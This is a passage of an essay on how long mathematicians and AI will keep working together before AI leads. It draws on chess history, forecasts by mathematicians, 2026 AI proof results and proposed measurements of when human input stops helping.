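The argument also depends on AI research being nearly as easy to check as mathematics. But a training method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, and finding out can be slow and expensive. AI research is therefore probably harder to check than a proof but easier to check than a business decision.

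Hilton and Patel disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because Hilton set aside the effect of AI on AI research, which is largely what Patel's forecast is about. A commenter suggested that leaving it out might be "doing a lot of the work" in Hilton's forecast, since a model that is superhuman at everything easy to check could take over much of the engineering in AI research. Hilton told the commenter that AI research "might be a different story" from the rest of the economy.

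Hilton's and Patel's dates overlap. If we count models as superhuman at proving from late 2026, Hilton's gap of two to five years would end between late 2028 and late 2031, a range that includes Patel's deadline of 2030. They differ more about what would close the gap. Hilton thinks companies would have to collect feedback from each kind of work, so some jobs could take much longer than others. Patel thinks automated AI research would produce systems that can do nearly all jobs at about the same time.

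## How long will people and AI work together before AI leads?

AI could be better than every mathematician at mathematics and still do better with a mathematician's help. Kyler Siegel, a geometer at the University of Southern California, treats these as separate milestones. Yang, Mulat and Chen (2026), in *Future of Math with AI, According to Mathematicians*, summarise his framework. He defines a mathematical superintelligence as a machine that does essentially every part of mathematics, including research, clearly better than any person, and he distinguishes two types:

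- **Type 1:** people < AI < people + AI
- **Type 2:** people < AI = people + AI

With type 1, the person is a worse mathematician than the AI but could still improve its work by noticing a promising direction it had missed, much as a proofreader can catch mistakes in the work of a much better writer. With type 2, the person adds nothing.

Siegel expects three stages.

1. AI is a productivity tool. It searches the literature, explains unfamiliar fields and runs computations.
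2. Type 1 arrives. AI turns a roughly stated lemma into a precise one and proves it, or writes a full paper from general guidance. The mathematician works more like a project manager.
3. Type 2 arrives. AI carries out long research projects with little or no guidance.

The centaur period, in which a person and an AI together do better mathematics than the AI alone, ends when the third stage begins. Siegel's definition covers nearly all of mathematics at once, but AI can reach the third stage in proving theorems while people still help choose which ones to prove. His two types also leave out the case where adding a person makes the result worse, as already happens in chess.

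### What happened in chess

In May 1997, IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½. A year later, Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in the first match of "Advanced Chess", in which each player could consult a computer. They drew 3–3. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess without computers a month earlier, so the computers seem to have removed much of his advantage.

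Freestyle chess tournaments, which allowed any combination of people and computers, began online in 2005. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the first with three ordinary computers, finishing ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Their main skill was using the programs well.

It's harder to say when human help stopped mattering in chess. Computers were clearly ahead of people by 2006, when the program Deep Fritz beat the world champion Vladimir Kramnik 4–2. But the writer Kevin Kelly reported that in a 2014 freestyle event, teams of people and computers won 53 games, while computers alone won 42. Those totals don't account for the number or strength of the entrants, so they are only weak evidence that people still helped.

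Today a person can add little to a computer's chess. In correspondence chess, players can consult programs for days over each move, and nearly all top-level games end in draws. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *Centaur Math* (2026) that anyone who ignored the computer's advice would now play worse. He calls the centaur period in chess "short", but if the 2014 results are a fair guide, it lasted at least eight years after computers had clearly overtaken people.

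### Why mathematics may go differently

If perfect play in chess leads to a draw, as most experts believe, a program that never loses can't improve its result against a perfect opponent. Mathematics has no such limit because, as Tao (2026) points out in *Math 2.0*, there are infinitely many problems and they can always get harder. He also says that most problems at the current frontier remain unsolved even after massive spending on computing. An AI could therefore be far ahead of people and still have plenty of room to improve, though people may not be able to help it.

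Chess programs also no longer need people to supply theory. AlphaZero learned from the rules alone, while language models learned mathematics from centuries of human writing. Tao's *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) describes canonicalization, in which mathematicians restate a result in its natural generality, find the right proof and absorb it into the standard tools of the field. Tao calls this the slowest stage of mathematical work and the least suited to AI, and notes that the models were trained on its output. If people stopped doing it, future models might have worse material to learn from, unless AI learned to do it too.

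The biggest difference between chess and mathematics is that chess players want to win, while mathematicians want several things. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* reports Tao's argument that these goals used to support one another. Solving a hard problem usually also helped people understand the subject. A proof that nobody can understand solves the problem without doing that, so the centaur period, when people and AI work together, may end at different times for different goals.

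### From "very shortly" to no end at all

Jacob Tsimerman, a Canadian mathematician who won a Fields Medal in July 2026 and announced that he was joining OpenAI's safety team, gave the shortest estimate. He told Understanding AI that he was confident AI would "very shortly" be clearly better than people at the work professional mathematicians do today. He doubts that theory building will remain a human strength, because people had made similar predictions about competition problems and then about research. But Tsimerman was predicting when AI would surpass people, which could happen years before people stop being useful to it.

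In late 2025, Timothy Gowers asked GPT-5 about a statement he needed for a proof, and it gave him a proof of the statement in about 20 seconds. He thought this would have taken him roughly an hour. He suggested that mathematicians had entered a "brief but enjoyable era" in which AI greatly sped up their research but still needed them. That prediction was about producing proofs, and by July 2026 he was also thinking about what might follow. According to *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), he imagined mathematicians as curators who choose from "a vast sea of AI-generated mathematics" and write books about it. These curators would help other people understand theorems but wouldn't help the AI prove them.

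Daniel Litt presented a more detailed, year-by-year scenario at a summit at OpenAI in August. The participants assumed that AI would become superhuman at mathematics, and Litt described how progress could stall anyway. He says the scenario is "not a prediction" and that he expects mathematicians to adapt.

- **2026:** The number of papers grows rapidly, and different groups use the same models to solve the same problems.
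- **2027:** Universities still reward people for publishing theorems, so researchers ask models to choose conjectures, settle them and check the work. Hardly anyone reads the results.
- **2028:** Formalization becomes cheap, and models repair many errors in older papers.
- **2029 onward:** Models take over every remaining part of the work, including theory building. People may still direct computing toward questions they like.

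In this scenario, much of the collaboration is gone by 2027, two years before models can do everything. Researchers stop contributing their expertise because it no longer advances their careers, even though it could still help. In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Litt says there is "a chance" that human expertise in mathematics will be "totally lost". If so, the period when people and AI work together could end partly because people got worse at mathematics.

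Fortnow gives no date. Writing in August 2026, he compared AI to a fairly good PhD student with very broad knowledge who still needs direction, encouragement and verification. He defines "Math AGI" as the point when, with rare exceptions, no person can solve a problem that AI can't. He thinks AI may never fully get there. Even if it does, people and AI could continue to work together, because they might solve problems together that neither could solve alone.

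Yu Deng, another 2026 Fields medallist, expects the partnership to last. He told Understanding AI that people would supply new theories and frameworks while AI worked out technical details, and that mathematicians would keep redefining what counts as a detail. Mathematicians adapted to calculators and algebra software in the same way. His argument depends on people always finding something else they do better, which Tsimerman doubts.

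The view that predicts the longest collaboration would hold even if AI had no weaknesses. In *We’re gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, a guest post on Tao's blog, Sahai (2026) argues that society will need more people who can understand what AI discovers. He imagines an AI that proposes a one-terawatt fusion power plant based on principles no person had thought of. A proof that the design is safe would not be enough, because it would hold only for a particular model of the plant. People would need to understand that model and the evidence for it before deciding whether to build.

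Sahai accepts that AI may be more reliable than people at proving such guarantees. He answers the objection that AI could reduce the number of mathematicians needed by helping each one do more, saying that deep understanding takes people time. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) expect people to keep formulating and ranking questions even if they no longer make much difference to research. These arguments, like Braverman's view that people should decide which mathematics matters, support keeping people involved, but they don't show that people would help AI produce more theorems.

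### Who did what in 2026

OpenAI's model disproved the unit-distance conjecture in May. Asia Times reports that within about a week, human researchers had adapted the disproof's central technique to settle the sum-product conjecture. In this case, people recognised where else an idea from AI would work.

By November, the main ideas in some papers came from AI. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes one such paper, by Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song. The paper gives a method for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. The method makes no random choices, and its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network. Earlier methods came extremely close, but closing the gap had been an open problem for decades, and Dana Moshkovitz had spent about two years on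 it.

Khanna and colleagues write that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", using GPT-6.2 Astra, with "minimal human intellectual intervention". They then verified, simplified and clarified the argument. A few weeks earlier, Britain's Academy for the Mathematical Sciences had listed "providing key ideas" among the human contributions that would remain essential (quoted in Tao, 2026, *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world*). One paper can't refute a claim about the whole field, but it shows that people don't always have to provide the key ideas, even for a long-standing problem.

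Two other algorithm papers from the same month describe a different division of labour: *Constant-Round Massively Parallel Algorithms for Approximate MSTs in Metric Spaces* (2026) and *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026).

| Subject | What AI did | What the authors say they did |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum spanning trees | Generated the main ideas | Verified, simplified and clarified |
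| Approximate spanning trees on many computers | Discussed the ideas with the authors and improved the writing | Developed the ideas in those discussions and verified everything |
| Shortest paths | Helped with some proofs, drafting and explanation | No separate statement |

The shortest-path paper describes a smaller role for AI than the work by Khanna and colleagues, even though it cites that work and so at least its final version came later. The shift from one kind of collaboration to another is therefore uneven even within a single field. These accounts come from the researchers themselves, who may understate AI's part to protect their own credit or overstate it to attract attention.

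Levent Alpöge's work on the Riemann hypothesis falls between these cases, because he chose where to search and Claude did more of the work after that. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that, once he had found the right setting for the search, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Among other things, Claude suggested building a chain of transformations whose length grows with the square root of the number of terms in a sum over primes. Alpöge says this one detail would astonish other mathematicians.

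Claude had much less guidance on its August result about the zeros of the zeta function. Scientific American reports that Claude tried 650 ideas that failed and used 60 other copies of itself to check its approaches, while the staff mostly told it to "keep going". According to Anthropic, Claude recommended that a human number theorist validate the findings. Two of the company's mathematicians, including Alpöge, then studied how the findings related to earlier work.

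The full proof doesn't show that harder results still need an expert's direction. Alpöge guided it, and hardly anyone guided the weaker August result, but by then Claude also had three more months of other people's discoveries to build on. Alpöge's own timeline starts with a result that OpenAI released in October. Only a run without him, using the same model and the same starting knowledge, could show how much he added.

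People can also help AI by building better tools and writing the proofs it follows, so counting prompts alone would miss some of their contribution. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* describes instructions of only a few words during the formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, such as "Push Mazur to be done soon." But the same agents had failed before they had a platform for coordinating their work, and they followed a human account of the proof from 1995.

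Another clue is that different groups keep getting the same results, which would make sense if the models mattered more than the people using them. Litt mentions three groups that found very similar proofs of a conjecture by Uriel Feige almost simultaneously, and two of the groups said AI had found their proofs. On November 23, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem, and Aaronson thought the techniques looked similar. These cases aren't conclusive, because mathematicians have often made the same discovery independently, and the laboratories follow each other's work closely.

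### The end date depends on the task

For many open problems, AI no longer needs a person's help to find a proof. Tao says in *Math 2.0* that, increasingly often, the person prompting a model needs no special expertise. Almost all the results in OpenAI's October release came from one agent and one prompt. People chose the problems, but someone who only copies a known conjecture into a prompt isn't contributing to the proof. Runge (2026) says in *On AI and Progress in Mathematics* that AI is now better than the best mathematicians at both proving and validating results.

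Cost matters too, because the money spent on a mathematician's time could instead buy more attempts by the model. By the rough estimates given earlier, each problem with a published result in the October release cost $1,100 to $11,000 in computing, including the failures. If a mathematician costs $2,500 a week, they would have to produce an additional result about every two working days at the low estimate, or about every month at the high one, to be a better use of money than extra computing. Few people could manage the faster rate, and even the slower one would be difficult on open problems. But this comparison only applies to problems like those in the release. If the model can't solve a problem however many times it tries, good human direction could be worth far more.

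Checking proofs is probably the next job AI takes over from people. Khanna and colleagues verified their own paper, but the shortest-path paper came with Lean files. Confirming that formal statements mean what they should may remain a human job for longer.

AI will take longer to lead in explaining proofs than in generating or verifying them. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) summarizes Tao's account, in which a proof has to be generated, verified, explained, published and finally absorbed into the standard theory. AI is strong at generation and improving quickly at verification, but the other stages still need people. The Riemann proof shows that verification can come well before explanation. After several programs had accepted the proof, Kevin Buzzard remarked that "we don't even know why the theorem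 is true" (quoted in McBurnett, *After the heroes*, 2026).

AI can help people understand mathematics, as it did when Moshkovitz used Astra to study the Unique Games proof, and it may eventually write better explanations than any person. But people can't be left out when their own understanding is the goal. Siegel's comparison works for tasks where only the output matters, such as finding a correct proof. It can't predict when people will stop working to understand mathematics, which depends on whether they still want to learn and whether anyone will pay them to do it.

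Choosing problems is the part of mathematics where it is hardest to predict when AI will lead. People chose the famous problems that AI has solved, largely because those problems already existed, so this is weak evidence about whether a model would have chosen worse ones.

### How to tell when it has ended

*From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes Tao's advice that any claim about future AI should specify the task, field, tools, cost, human supervision and measure of success. A date for the end of the centaur period needs the same details, which several measurements could supply.

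| What to measure | What would suggest the end |
|---|---|
| Results from a model alone and from the same model with an expert, at equal total cost | The expert no longer improves the results |
| Results when experts and non-experts guide the same model | Expertise makes no difference |
| New theorems that people have proved but not released | Models can prove nearly all of them |
| Statements in papers about what AI did | People rarely supply the main ideas |
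| New research questions from people and models, with the source hidden | Mathematicians prefer to work on the models' questions |

Comparing a model with and without an expert is the most direct test, and it would need many problems of different difficulty. The expert would appear useless on easy problems, which the model would solve alone, and on extremely hard ones, which it would fail to solve even with help. The most informative problems are those that the model solves only sometimes. The unreleased theorems would test Fortnow's definition of Math AGI, though only on problems that people had already solved.

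Counting solved problems is easier but less informative. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, used Wikipedia and Claude to count solutions to famous open problems. From 2015 to 2025, people solved about three a year, with no stated use of AI. In 2026 there were 13 claimed solutions, all involving AI, although one was a candidate theory of quantum gravity rather than a mathematical proof. The count shows how suddenly AI became important, but it doesn't separate solutions that an expert guided from those a model found alone.

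Authors' statements would show the change in more detail if journals asked everyone the same questions, such as who chose the problem, who had the main idea and who found the errors. The statements would still lag behind what models can do. Etingof and Gerovitch expect high costs, restricted access and slow-moving institutions to delay the effects of AI on mathematics, so people could keep working with AI on proofs for years after their help was no longer needed. The strongest sign that this period had ended would be that results get worse when an expert overrules the machine, as happens in chess.
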